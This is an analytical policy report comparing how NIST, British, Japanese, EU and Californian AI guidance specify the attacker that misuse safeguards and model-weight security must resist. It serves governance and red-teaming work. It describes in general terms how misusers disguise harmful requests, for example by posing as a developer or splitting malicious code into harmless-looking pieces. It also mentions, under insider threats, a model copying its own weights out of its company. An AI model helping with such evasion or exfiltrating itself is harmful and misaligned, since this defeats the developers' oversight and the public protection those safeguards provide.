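NIST gives a simple calculation of how automation could increase harm. If a model takes over a task that fills 20% of the time an attack requires, each attack takes 80% as long, so the same attackers can carry out 1/0.8 = 1.25 times as many. If harm rises in proportion to the number of attacks, it also increases by 25%. NIST warns that the real effect could be smaller, because the additional targets may be harder to break into, or larger, because attacks that require less work may attract more attackers.

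The example is relevant to which attacker developers should assume because it involves no novices. Safeguards that stop only beginners would address accessibility but not the extra quarter.

A second difficulty is that a cyber attacker may need very little skill to get past a safeguard. NIST points out that harmful and legitimate requests often look the same. Someone who wants to break into a program can claim to be its developer looking for flaws to fix, and someone writing a fraudulent email can ask for help with an "outreach" message. A user can also ask separately for pieces of code that do harm only in combination. A specification for cyber misuse therefore has to cover how attackers will disguise their requests as well as their technical ability, because a red team of skilled engineers who ask openly for malware would test a safeguard poorly.

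NIST also asks how many attempts the attacker gets. Someone testing an attack on their own computer can let a model fail a hundred times, but someone attacking a closely watched network may get one chance. The cost of running the model also matters, and NIST suggests that testers estimate what a threat actor might be willing to pay. Few other parts of the draft treat resources as something a tester can measure.

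Some people who want to misuse a model for hacking can also hack the company that owns it. Where a break-in would undermine other safeguards, NIST recommends that developers consider whether their security would stop the attackers they have identified, "potentially up to and including nation-state threat actors". For a deployed model, it says developers should judge account checks and refusals against the resources and sophistication of the adversaries these measures are meant to stop. But the developer decides which adversaries those are, so a company can follow this advice with refusals that stop only amateurs.

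### What became of the draft

NIST published the first draft of its misuse risk guidelines in July 2024 and received comments from more than 70 experts. The second draft added appendices on biology, chemistry and cyber attacks, according to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, which invited further comments until 15 March 2025. The most concrete descriptions of attackers are in these appendices, so they have been through only one round of public comment.

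The political basis of the work soon changed. The draft cites President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked on 20 January 2025, five days after the draft came out. In June 2025 the US Commerce Department turned the AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

No final version seems to have followed. A March 2026 note in Werner (2024), *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models*, still describes the guide as a voluntary framework and an active project, but gives its status only as of August 2025. A reference page on the institute's publications, *NIST AI 600-1*, lists other American work, including a February 2026 CAISI initiative on AI agents and a March 2026 NIST report, AI 800-4, on gaps in monitoring AI systems after release. Monitoring can reveal who misuses a model, which would help developers write better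 threat profiles. But neither project appears to replace the 2025 advice on choosing an attacker, so a draft nearly two years old is still the fullest American guidance on the question.

### Britain's five steps

British guidance is much less specific about attackers. UK AISI, as the AI Security Institute is known for short, published its principles for evaluating misuse safeguards on 4 February 2025. The abstract of *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* describes them as a step-by-step plan, which comes with a "lightweight template" for developers. The template turns the principles into questions for a developer to answer. The plan has five steps:

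1. State what the safeguards must achieve.
2. List the safeguards and describe them.
3. Gather and document evidence that they work.
4. Plan regular reassessments.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient.

Assumptions about the attacker enter at the first step, when a company sets requirements for its safeguards. The AI Security Institute suggests that the company derive these from its own safety framework, commitments or usage policy. For example, a rule that users may not carry out malicious cyber attacks with the model becomes a requirement that the safeguards prevent users from doing so. Taken literally, this covers every user, however skilled or well funded, and probably no safeguard could meet it. The institute adds that it is "valuable" for a requirement to include the threat actors considered and any assumptions made.

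Naming the actor makes a requirement testable. A red team can test a requirement to stop "a person with no security training who has one account and a month to spare", but a requirement to stop "users" is too vague to test. However, the institute only calls this part valuable, and it leaves the choice of actor to the company.

The later steps can't correct a poorly chosen requirement, because the company weighs all its evidence against the requirement it wrote at the start. That evidence may come from red-teaming, existing sets of harmful requests or automated attacks. If the requirement covers only a weak attacker, the company can carry out the remaining steps honestly and still reach a reassuring answer.

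The institute leaves the actor open because it designed the process to work across different threats, so the same five steps have to suit a developer worried about pathogens and one worried about fraud. UK AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents the safety case by Clymer and colleagues, which shows how a developer might fill in the details for one attacker.

The AI Security Institute also recommends that third parties either gather some of the evidence or assess what the developer has gathered. It sees value in sharing the final justification with them for criticism and in publishing a version without sensitive details. A reviewer could then object that the company had prepared for the wrong attacker. The public could raise the same objection only if the published version kept the description of the attacker, though it could leave out the design of the filters.

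### Japan's access points

Japan AISI's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025) is for businesses that build or provide systems based on large language models. Many of them use another company's model, which affects what they can test.

Like NIST's taxonomy, the guide sorts tests into black-box, white-box and gray-box according to how much the testers know about the system's internal structure. Japan AISI notes that black-box tests come closest to an attacker's position, while white-box tests can check more defences. But if a business rents a commercial model, it can basically do only black-box tests on that part of the system. The testers' knowledge therefore depends partly on the supplier, while a real attacker might have learned more from a leak or a former employee. Japan AISI also treats gray-box tests as a special case of white-box tests, so a company following its guide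 may report a "white-box" result when its testers had only partial knowledge, which NIST would call gray-box.

The guide is more distinctive on where the attacker is. Japan AISI gives three main access points: the internet, the offices or development sites of the organisation and its contractors, and the data centre. An attacker on the internet is usually an outsider with no inside knowledge, but could be an employee posing as one. At an office, the attacker may be a member of staff, a developer or an intruder who has got through the firewall. In a data centre, the attacker could be an administrator with special privileges or someone who has broken into the building.

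This includes insiders, whom a test through the chat window would miss. Most insiders are a greater concern for theft and tampering than for misuse, because a person who wants forbidden advice from a chatbot can usually open an account. Insiders matter for misuse when they can switch off a filter or give an outsider access to an unprotected model.

The red team first lists possible access points and attackers, then selects among them for each attack scenario. It ranks the scenarios according to the time and budget available for testing. This is practical, but it means the tester's budget limits the simulated attacker. A small company will tend to test against a weaker attacker than a large one, even if both face the same criminals. Japan AISI warns that red teams have limited time and resources, and that real attackers may succeed even if all of the red team's attacks fail.

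Japan AISI also addresses randomness more directly than the other institutes do. Because a model's answers vary from one try to the next, it recommends setting a clear criterion for success and deciding how many times to repeat each attack. A developer needs both the criterion and the repeated attempts to estimate a failure rate, but the guide doesn't specify an acceptable rate.

Japan AISI defines the attacker's goals broadly, listing seven concerns that every exercise should address, including toxic output, misinformation, privacy and dangerous uses of the system. The red team concentrates on attacks that are likely to succeed and would seriously harm either the business or AI safety more generally. Examples of business damage include lost sales, a lower share price and shareholder lawsuits. NIST's draft is instead about harm to public safety and national security. An attack that embarrasses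 a company may therefore be a high priority under the Japanese guidance but hardly matter under NIST's. A team that thinks mainly about the company's losses could also overlook attacks that get the system to help with a weapon.

### The three approaches compared

| | NIST draft | AI Security Institute | Japan AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | At least what the attacker could find out | For the developer to state as an assumption | None, part or all of the system's internal structure |
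| Access | Every level the attacker might have, up to the weights | Use of the system, or attempts to gain it; theft is outside the scope | Internet, office or development site, data centre |
| Resources | Comparable to those of a relevant threat actor, with help for the red team where it falls short | For the developer to state as an assumption | Limited by the red team's time and budget |
| Goal | Harm to public safety or national security, or an easier proxy | Whatever the company's own rules forbid | Harm under seven headings, ranked partly by damage to the business |
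| Minimum attacker | None | None | None |
| Force | Voluntary draft | Voluntary recommendations | Voluntary guide |

The institutes also differ on the rules testers should follow. NIST recommends lifting terms of service that hinder red teams. Japan AISI expects a team testing someone else's model to respect the supplier's terms, including any query limits. Testers who don't own the model can't easily avoid these terms, but a criminal would not feel bound by them. A company that builds on a rented model may therefore need the supplier's permission, or the supplier's own test results, before it can say much about what a determined attacker could do.

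GovAI's report on biological misuse says that there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards are effective, and these documents don't provide one. A developer could follow all of them and still prepare only for a lone novice. It would have to explain that choice in its records under NIST's guidance, and might have to defend it to outside reviewers under the British advice. Even if the reviewers disagreed, the guidance would not oblige the developer to test against a stronger attacker.

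## Which attackers does the EU Code of Practice name?

Unlike the guidance from the American, British and Japanese institutes, the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI sets a minimum attacker that signatories must be able to stop, but only for theft. A company that signs the Code must protect its model weights against at least a thief with the team size, time and budget given in the text. The Code gives no such figures for people who misuse a model through an ordinary account, and the company largely decides for itself which of them its safeguards should stop.

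*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, covers theft and misuse in its safety and security chapter, published on 10 July 2025. The chapter applies to models with systemic risk, the AI Act's term for large-scale risks specific to the most capable general-purpose models. The European Commission calls the Code a voluntary tool in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, so the Code's requirements are promises by the companies that sign it. Commitment 5 covers "safety mitigations", which include misuse safeguards, and Commitment 6 covers "security mitigations", which protect the model weights.

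### The thief

Under Measure 6.1, each signatory writes a Security Goal specifying the threat actors that its security should stop. These have to include "non-state external threats", insiders and any other threat actors the company expects. The glossary defines non-state external threats as hostile operations by non-state actors that:

- are roughly comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals;
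- spend several months and up to €1 million on the specific operation;
- already have major infrastructure for cyberattacks;
- have no existing access to the company.

The glossary also defines "including" to mean that whatever follows is the minimum. A company's Security Goal must therefore cover the ten professionals, not only amateurs, and it may also cover stronger thieves.

The Code describes attackers' resources well and their access clearly, but it doesn't cover what they know about the company's defences. It also sets no tolerated failure rate. Commitment 6 requires only that the risk from theft and unauthorised access be "acceptable".

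The Code defines insiders but gives no numbers for them. They may be senior managers, researchers, disgruntled employees or industrial spies who have joined the staff. The category also covers accidental leaks and a model that copies its own weights out of the company. Appendix 4 lists protections against insiders, such as background checks, staff training and sandboxes (isolated environments in which a model runs).

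Measure 6.1 doesn't mention states. A company that expects a state to try to steal its weights must include that state among the "other expected threat actors", but the company decides which actors to expect. It must take into account its models' current and expected capabilities, and a more capable model is presumably more attractive to a foreign intelligence service. A leading developer would find it hard to argue that no state was interested. Still, the text sets no capability level above which a company must automatically include states in its security goal.

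Other provisions make the minimum more flexible. A company may introduce the required protections in stages as its model becomes more capable. It may also replace a listed protection with another that achieves the same objective, if it explains why.

The third provision exempts a model from Commitment 6 if its capabilities are inferior to those of at least one model that anyone can download. The exemption makes sense because a thief would gain little by stealing the weaker model. But the Code doesn't explain how to compare capabilities. It isn't clear, for example, whether a model counts as inferior if it is worse than a downloadable one at most tasks but better at designing pathogens. The exemption also covers more models over time, because each stronger open model may exempt older closed ones. It doesn't apply to Commitment 5, so a company with an exempt model still needs misuse safeguards.

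### Where the figures come from

RAND, an American research organisation, published nearly the same description of an attacker a year earlier in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). The report sorts operations against AI companies into five categories of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5.

| Category | People | Time | Budget | Starting position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure or access |
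| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable person | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal infrastructure, no access |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major infrastructure, no access; insiders have fewer resources but significant access |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from various professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources |
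| OC5: top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State-level infrastructure and access developed over decades |

The thief described in the Code matches the outside attacker in RAND's OC3 category, except that the budget is in euros instead of dollars. Samwald and colleagues moved insiders into a separate definition. RAND's examples of OC3 include famous criminal hacking groups, well-resourced terrorist organisations and industrial spies, so the Code sets a serious minimum, though OC3 is only the middle of RAND's scale. An OC4 team has ten times as many people and ten times the money, and RAND estimates that the top cyber nations can each carry out more than 100 OC4 operations a year.

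RAND built the scale from written sources and interviews with 32 experts, including government security specialists and staff of leading AI companies. It listed 38 ways to attack a company and estimated, from 1 to 5, how feasible each one was for each category of attacker. It then defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each meant to stop the corresponding category, so SL3 is meant to stop OC3. A protection against a particular attack belongs to the lowest level whose attackers could feasibly carry it out, meaning a score above 1.

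Eight of the 38 attacks are probably infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5. A company that plans only for the Code's minimum can therefore leave out protections it would need against a state. But the experts agreed much more about what OC1 to OC3 could do than about OC4 and OC5. This is one reason to set the minimum at OC3, since a rule about states would be based on less reliable estimates.

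The €1 million also buys more than it seems to, because it covers only the specific operation and the thieves already have their infrastructure. RAND explains that well-equipped attackers reuse their tools, so one more attack costs them much less than it would cost a newcomer starting from scratch. A company that considered only the newcomer's costs could easily conclude that a break-in was beyond the budget.

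RAND's scores estimate the chance that a single operation succeeds, and RAND warns that the chance of at least one success rises with the number of attempts. The Code's definition also describes a single operation and doesn't specify how many groups of ten professionals a company should expect to face.

None of these numbers applies directly to misuse. RAND limited its study to the theft, copying or mimicry of weights and left out the misuse of legitimate programming interfaces. Its scale measures skill at breaking into companies, which a misuser may not need. The Code may have numbers only for theft partly because Samwald and colleagues had a ready-made scale for thieves, while nothing as widely known existed for misusers.

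### The misuser

Measure 5.1 requires safety mitigations that are "appropriate", which includes being "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure (e.g. fine-tuning attacks or jailbreaking)". The company must also account for how it releases the model. The measure has no further description of the attacker.

The two examples correspond to what NIST calls query access and model control, and which one matters depends on the release. The measure doesn't mention the attacker's skill, time, money or number of accounts.

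"Sufficiently" robust safeguards are those robust enough to keep systemic risks acceptable, a standard that doesn't specify the attackers either. Under Commitment 4, each company writes its own criteria for what is acceptable. To apply those criteria to a safeguard, the company has to decide who will attack it.

Under Appendix 3.3, the more a company relies on a safeguard when it judges a risk acceptable, the more thoroughly it must test that safeguard, including under adversarial pressure. Light testing may be enough for a model too weak to help anyone make a weapon, but filters need much harder tests if the company would not release the model without them. Testers must use at least state-of-the-art techniques and consider how far the safeguards work as planned, how far people can get around them or already have, and how likely their effectiveness is to change.

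Appendix 3.2 comes closest to describing the misuser. It covers elicitation, which is technical work to bring out everything a model can do, for example by fine-tuning it, writing better prompts or giving it tools. Companies must use at least state-of-the-art elicitation in their evaluations, and must at least "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors relevant to the systemic risk scenario".

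However, the company writes that scenario. Measure 2.2 requires "appropriate" scenarios for each systemic risk. The company decides how many to write and how detailed to make them, but those choices must also be appropriate. The glossary defines a systemic risk scenario only as one in which a systemic risk from a model might materialise, and doesn't require it to specify the attacker's skill, budget or time.

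Suppose one company's scenario for biological weapons involves a student with no laboratory training who copies jailbreaks from a forum, and another's involves three biologists and a programmer who fine-tunes the model through a paid interface. The two companies must match different attackers, even if their models are equally capable.

The first company still can't use students as its testers, because the Code requires state-of-the-art elicitation whatever the scenario. Its choice of attacker matters more when it interprets the results. If its expert testers get past the filters after three weeks, the company can argue that the student never would have, and that the filters are therefore sufficiently robust. The second company would find it much harder to argue this about its programmer.

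Appendix 3.2 requires testers to match an attacker's elicitation capabilities, but it doesn't require them to match the attacker's persistence or supply of accounts.

The Code sets firmer limits on the attacker's goal. Every signatory has to assess four systemic risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents;
- loss of control over a model;
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks;
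- harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

For weapons and cyberattacks, the risk includes both lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors and increasing the impact they can achieve. Both parts appear compulsory, because "including" marks a minimum and the glossary extends its definitions to grammatical variations of a term. This may be the best textual argument against a company that considers only novices. Lower barriers mainly concern people who couldn't otherwise attack, but greater impact also concerns people who already could, so a company whose scenarios all involve an untrained student has arguably assessed only half of the risk.

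But the argument doesn't establish how capable the stronger attacker must be. A company could add one scenario with a trained chemist working alone and still leave out a well-funded group.

The two specifications look like this side by side:

| | Theft of weights | Misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Not stated | Not stated, beyond the skill at elicitation of the actors in the company's scenario |
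| Access | None at first for outsiders; insiders have access to sensitive resources | Depends on how the company releases the model |
| Resources | About ten professionals, several months, up to €1 million and major infrastructure; no figures for insiders | Whatever the company's scenario assumes |
| Goal | Unauthorised release, access or theft | Four compulsory systemic risks, plus any others the company identifies |
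| Tolerated failure | "Acceptable" risk | "Acceptable" risk |
| Minimum attacker | Yes | No |

A company could plan for ten professional hackers when it protects its model weights, and for the novice described by Clymer and colleagues, who has under $30,000, when it tests its safeguards against biological misuse. The Code would not clearly forbid this if the company also had some scenario for a more capable misuser.

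The Code specifies how well the weights must resist a criminal group with €1 million, but not how well the chat interface must resist the same group. There is a reasonable case for protecting the weights more strongly, because a developer can often fix a jailbreak or ban a user but can't undo a theft. However, the group doesn't need to steal anything if it can open an account and get the same help.

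### How much freedom the company really has

A defender of the Code could reply that the company has much less freedom than this suggests, because Measure 5.1 is only one of its obligations. The company must also use good methods, allow for error and justify its decisions to the AI Office, the Commission body that oversees such models. On this view, a company that chose a conveniently weak attacker would fail several other requirements.

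The word "appropriate" is the weakest support for this view. The glossary defines it as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk. That rules out a clearly unsuitable attacker, such as one who gives up after a single refusal, but it doesn't determine whether to assume a novice or a trained scientist, because each may be suitable for some risk.

The glossary defines "state of the art" as the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond "best practice", which means what providers of these models accept as best. Where the Code requires the state of the art, following the providers' common practice is therefore not enough. If they all tested their filters with old lists of jailbreaks, a signatory would still have to do better. After the work of Nasr and colleagues, it would be hard to call a test state of the art if the attackers hadn't adapted to the defence.

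But the state-of-the-art requirement applies more to a company's methods than to its assumptions about attackers. A company can use the best available attacks and still assume that only novices matter. The requirement comes closest to governing the choice of attacker in Measure 3.3, which requires companies to use state-of-the-art methods to model how a systemic risk could materialise. Such a method arguably considers several kinds of attacker, as NIST's draft recommends with its threat profiles, but the Code doesn't make this explicit.

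Measure 4.1 requires an "appropriate" safety margin but sets no minimum size. The margin has to allow for weak elicitation in tests, later improvements in the model and the chance that people will get around the safeguards. It helps more when a company has underestimated an attacker it considered than when it left an attacker out, because a margin based on a student's chance of success may be far too small for a state laboratory.

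The duties to explain are probably the most effective limit. Measure 7.2 requires a company to give the AI Office a detailed justification for why the risks are acceptable, and to list the foreseeable conditions under which it would no longer hold. A company whose justification relied on attackers being unskilled would presumably have to list the publication of an easy jailbreak. If one were published, Measure 7.6 would require the company to update its report.

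Measure 7.3 adds the results of the company's risk modelling, its assumptions about how people will use the model, and an explanation of how its safeguards satisfy Measure 5.1. Under Measure 10.1, the company must also keep records of its key decisions and its reasons for choosing particular methods, and give them to the AI Office on request.

These duties make it difficult for a company to choose a weak attacker without saying so. An official who read that a company had considered only untrained individuals could ask why, and the company would need an answer. But the official would have no figure by which to judge that answer. The AI Office could cite the glossary to object to a Security Goal written for three amateur hackers, whereas it would have to argue that a misuse scenario written for three amateur chemists was inappropriate.

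The reporting rules also treat the two attackers differently. Measure 7.3 requires a description of the Security Goal, so the report must cover the thief. It has no matching requirement for the misuser, so a reader may have to infer who that is from the risk modelling and the description of the tests. The public may learn even less, because companies publish summaries only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they may remove sensitive details.

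Appendix 3.5 generally requires companies to have independent evaluators test the model too, unless they can't find qualified ones or the model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with one already judged safe. Appendix 3.4 gives examples of qualifications for testers, such as a relevant doctorate or three years of work in the field, and suggests that at least 20 business days are appropriate for most evaluations. These figures set a rough standard for the testers but don't specify which attackers they stand in for. The 20 days also have to cover designing the evaluation and analysing the results, while the thief described in the Code has several months.

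After release, Measure 3.5 requires companies to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access, including to the version with the fewest safety measures. A company may not take legal action against evaluators who follow certain rules, and normally can't delay publication of their findings for more than 30 business days. These evaluators could try attacks that the company never considered, but a successful attack wouldn't always force a change. The company has to update its report when something materially undermines its justification, and if the justification assumed a novice attacker, the company could say that a successful attack by experts doesn't undermine it.

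These rules considerably narrow a company's choice of attacker. They rule out careless testing, and a company that expects scrutiny would take a risk by choosing an implausible attacker. Two companies with similar models could still test against different attackers, except for theft by outsiders, where the glossary's figures ensure that the attackers are at least roughly similar.

### How the drafts changed

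The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) required security against "highly motivated and well-resourced non-state actors, including insider threats", in line with RAND's SL3. It encouraged, but did not require, companies that expected attacks by states to aim for SL4 or higher. The drafters wrote that they considered this level appropriate and anticipated feedback on it. SL3 was still the minimum in the third draft, according to *Take-Aways (AI)*, a summary on the Swiss legal website datenrecht.ch.

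In the final text, Samwald and colleagues removed SL3 as a requirement and put RAND's description of the attacker into the glossary. The text still cites RAND's report, but only as an example of guidance that companies can compare their security against. A signatory therefore has to stop roughly the same outsiders as before but no longer has to follow RAND's list of protections, since Appendix 4 has its own. The minimum also stays the same if RAND revises its levels.

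The final text is somewhat stricter about states than the second draft. A company that expects a state to attack must now include that state in its Security Goal, whereas the draft only encouraged the company to do more. But the final text seems to protect less. The second draft also covered unreleased "algorithmic insights", meaning technical knowledge about how to build better models, while the protections in the final Appendix 4 mostly concern the model's parameters. RAND has since applied its five attacker categories to such knowledge in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, which points out that some of it can be passed on in a brief conversation.

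The rules on misuse changed less consistently. The second draft required safety mitigations to be state-of-the-art and proportionate to the risk, but did not mention robustness against attackers. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) required companies to consider the "effectiveness and robustness" of their mitigations when analysing risks. The final Measure 5.1 improved on this by requiring the safeguards themselves to be robust under adversarial pressure.

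But other parts became looser. The second draft suggested that, for the highest risks, the hours engineers spent on elicitation should average 75% of those spent on the company's largest internal project outside safety, and 33% for lower risks. These targets applied to the testers' work and didn't describe an attacker, but they would have made it harder for companies to run only superficial tests. The drafters removed all such performance indicators in the third draft. The safety margin, which had to be "considerable" in the second draft, only has to be "appropriate" in the final text.

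The wording about misusers also changed. In the second draft, elicitation had to match "the realistic elicitation capabilities of potential misuse actors", while the final text refers to the actors relevant to the company's scenario. This ties the tests more closely to a particular path to harm, which should make them more informative, but it also gives more weight to a scenario that the company writes. Another change, however, makes it harder to leave out skilled attackers. The second draft gave lower barriers to entry as its example of how a model could increase the risk from weapons, and the final definition added greater impact.

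The drafters explained why they avoided strict rules for misuse safeguards. In the second draft, they wrote that few safeguards were known to work and that a fixed list could become outdated or even counterproductive, so they preferred to judge companies by outcomes. This is a good argument against prescribing particular filters, but a much weaker one against specifying an attacker, because outcomes can only be judged against a specified attacker. For theft, Samwald and colleagues specified the attacker and still let companies replace most of the listed protections with equivalent ones.

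The third draft also included a principle that measures should be specific enough for companies to have "a clear understanding of how to meet" them. The glossary's description of the thief largely satisfies that principle, but the phrase "sufficiently robust" doesn't unless the AI Office explains what it will accept.

### Since publication

The AI Office could supply such an explanation without rewriting the Code. Under Measure 2.1, signatories must take account of relevant information from the AI Office when they identify systemic risks, and they must use the same information when they model those risks. If the AI Office circulated descriptions of likely misusers, signatories would have to consider them but would not have to adopt the attackers described. This resembles the American suggestion that government bodies provide threat profiles, except that companies could ignore those profiles.

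In a statement in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, the chairs and vice-chairs who wrote the chapter asked for regular reviews, for example every two years, and for emergency updates in rare cases. They also wanted the AI Office to keep publishing compliance guidance as circumstances changed. A two-year cycle would put the first review in July 2027.

In September 2026, the European Commission's page on the Code offered only the July 2025 text. It mentioned Commission guidelines on key concepts and a taskforce of signatories, chaired by the AI Office, meant to help companies apply the Code consistently. The page didn't mention any guidance on which misusers companies should assume. The taskforce would be an obvious place to agree on such guidance, since its members already have to write the scenarios.

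## Does any law fix the attacker that a misuse safeguard must resist?

None of the main AI laws in the European Union, the United States or China specifies how capable an attacker a misuse safeguard must stop. Two American texts came closer by mentioning "sophisticated actors", but California's governor vetoed one and New York replaced the other. The remaining laws mostly require developers to test models and reduce risks, or to publish a safety framework and follow it, so developers still largely decide how capable an attacker to plan for.

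### What a law can require

Suppose a company tests its filters only against people with no scientific training. A trained chemist then gets past the filters after two months of trying and obtains help with a weapon. Whether the company has broken the law depends on the kind of duty it has.

A law could describe the attacker that a misuse safeguard must resist and limit how often such attackers may succeed. A company would then be at fault for a chemist's misuse of its model if the chemist fit the description and similar people succeeded more often than the law allowed. An official could check this before release by hiring a comparable chemist to try to get past the safeguard. The EU Code of Practice describes people who might steal model weights in roughly this way, but not people who might misuse the model.

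A law could instead require the company to publish a safety framework and keep to it. The chemist's success would not breach a framework that mentioned only novices, but it would breach one that promised to stop any individual working alone. The more a company promises, the more easily it can break the law, which gives it a reason to promise little.

Finally, a law could require reasonable care. A court would decide afterwards whether a careful company would have expected the chemist, and what it would have done. This would prevent the company from planning for whichever attacker suited it, but the company would have no way to know in advance which attackers it had to plan for.

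The American judge Learned Hand put reasonable care into a formula in 1947, in a case about a barge that had broken loose. A defendant is careless if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of a precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose a filter costs $2 million a year, and without it there is a one-in-a-thousand chance each year that someone causes $5 billion of damage. The expected loss is $5 million, so it would be careless to leave the filter out. If only a very skilled attacker could cause the damage, and the chance were one in ten thousand, the expected loss would be $500,000 and the company could do without the filter. Courts rarely have real numbers to put into the formula. But it shows that reasonable care involves no fixed attacker, only a probability that depends on all possible attackers together, and the two sides in a lawsuit would dispute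 that probability.

### The EU AI Act

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate their models with state-of-the-art tools. This includes "conducting and documenting adversarial testing of the model", as quoted in activeMind.legal's *Article 55*. Providers must also "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level", including risks from the use of the model.

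The first of these duties requires a provider to attack its own model, record what happens and use the results to identify and reduce systemic risks, but it doesn't require the model to pass the tests. The article doesn't specify which attackers the testers should imitate or how often their attacks may succeed. The duty to mitigate goes further, since a provider that found a serious weakness and did nothing would breach it, but the article doesn't specify how far the provider must reduce the risk.

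The best argument that Article 55 covers strong attackers comes from the definition of systemic risk, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* gives beside the text. The definition includes "reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on public health, safety and public security. A well-funded group might foreseeably try to use a chatbot to make a weapon, so a provider that never considered such a group has arguably not assessed its risks. But this only determines which attackers a provider has to consider, not which ones its safeguards have to stop.

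Article 55 also requires adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. *Recital 115* lists what providers should consider, including "circumvention of safety measures" alongside leaks and theft. The legislators therefore seem to have regarded jailbreaks as partly a cybersecurity problem, whereas the Code of Practice puts misuse safeguards and security under separate commitments. Recitals, however, only help interpret a law and create no duties.

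Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to be resilient against "attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance". The job candidate in David C's example, who hides instructions in a CV, is this kind of attacker. A user who talks a chatbot into helping with a weapon probably isn't, because the company has authorised the account even though it forbids the purpose. Article 15 also lists types of attack that providers must address where appropriate, including poisoned training data and inputs designed to cause mistakes. Like the NIST taxonomy, the list covers methods but not the attacker's skill, time or money.

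Article 55 has applied since 2 August 2025, although providers have until 2 August 2027 to make older models comply. Article 15 was due to apply from August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed it. It will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under other EU safety laws.

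### What signing the Code proves

The Code of Practice specifies the team size and budget of an attacker trying to steal model weights, but no company has to sign it. In 2025, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole Code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

*EU AI Act* (2025), an analysis by the law firm Latham & Watkins, explains that the Commission and the member states' AI Board endorsed the Code as one way for a company to show that it complies with the Act. The AI Office can still fine a company that follows the Code, though it will take the company's commitments into account when it sets the amount. A harmonised standard would offer more protection because it carries a presumption of compliance.

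Under *Article 55*, a provider that relies on neither the Code nor a standard must show "alternative adequate means of compliance". Latham & Watkins suggest that the AI Office may in practice expect these providers to adopt something comparable to the Code, but that requiring them to follow the Code would undermine its voluntary nature. The AI Office could therefore ask Meta how it protects its unpublished weights, but it would have trouble insisting that Meta plan for an attack by ten professionals with €1 million.

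Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also demand information and evaluate models itself. Evaluation may be the most important of these powers for misuse safeguards, because officials who test a model have to decide how skilled their testers should be and how long they may try. If the safeguards failed, the provider would have to explain why it had assumed a weaker attacker. The AI Office could thus establish, case by case, the minimum attacker that safeguards must resist, without any change to the Act. In 2025 Latham & Watkins found it unclear how the office would handle investigations of signatories, and the office has had the power to fine for only four months.

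### California's framework law

California relies on frameworks that companies write themselves. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties fall on "large frontier developers". These are developers that have trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework describing how it approaches ten matters.

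Several of these matters concern misuse safeguards. The framework has to cover how the developer applies mitigations, how it reviews whether they are adequate before it deploys a model, and how it uses third parties to assess whether they work. But the only item that mentions an attacker is about model weights. It covers cybersecurity practices to protect unreleased weights from "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". This phrase explicitly includes insiders, but it covers everyone and so doesn't indicate how capable an attacker developers should expect.

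SB 53 is more exact about the harm. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to death or serious injury for more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of property damage. One route to such harm is "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. That phrase specifies the quality of the help but not who receives it, so it covers both a novice and a state laboratory.

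Another route is a cyberattack, but only if the model acts "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". That excludes many ordinary misusers. The definition would probably cover a criminal who tells an AI agent to attack a hospital and then leaves it alone, but not one who directs the model at every step, even if the damage were the same. It would also mostly exclude NIST's example of existing attackers who save a fifth of their time by automating part of an attack. The EU Code covers cyber misuse more broadly, including help to human attackers.

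The definition also excludes information that people can find in substantially similar form elsewhere. This resembles NIST's idea of marginal risk, except that the other source can't be a foundation model. A developer therefore can't excuse dangerous answers on the grounds that a competitor's chatbot gives them too.

A framework written under SB 53 can therefore describe whatever misuser the developer finds plausible. If it promises that safeguards will stop a trained chemist and the developer breaks that promise, the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which is under 0.2% of a year's revenue even for the smallest company in this group. SB 53 also doesn't forbid the developer to replace the chemist with a novice, though the developer must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

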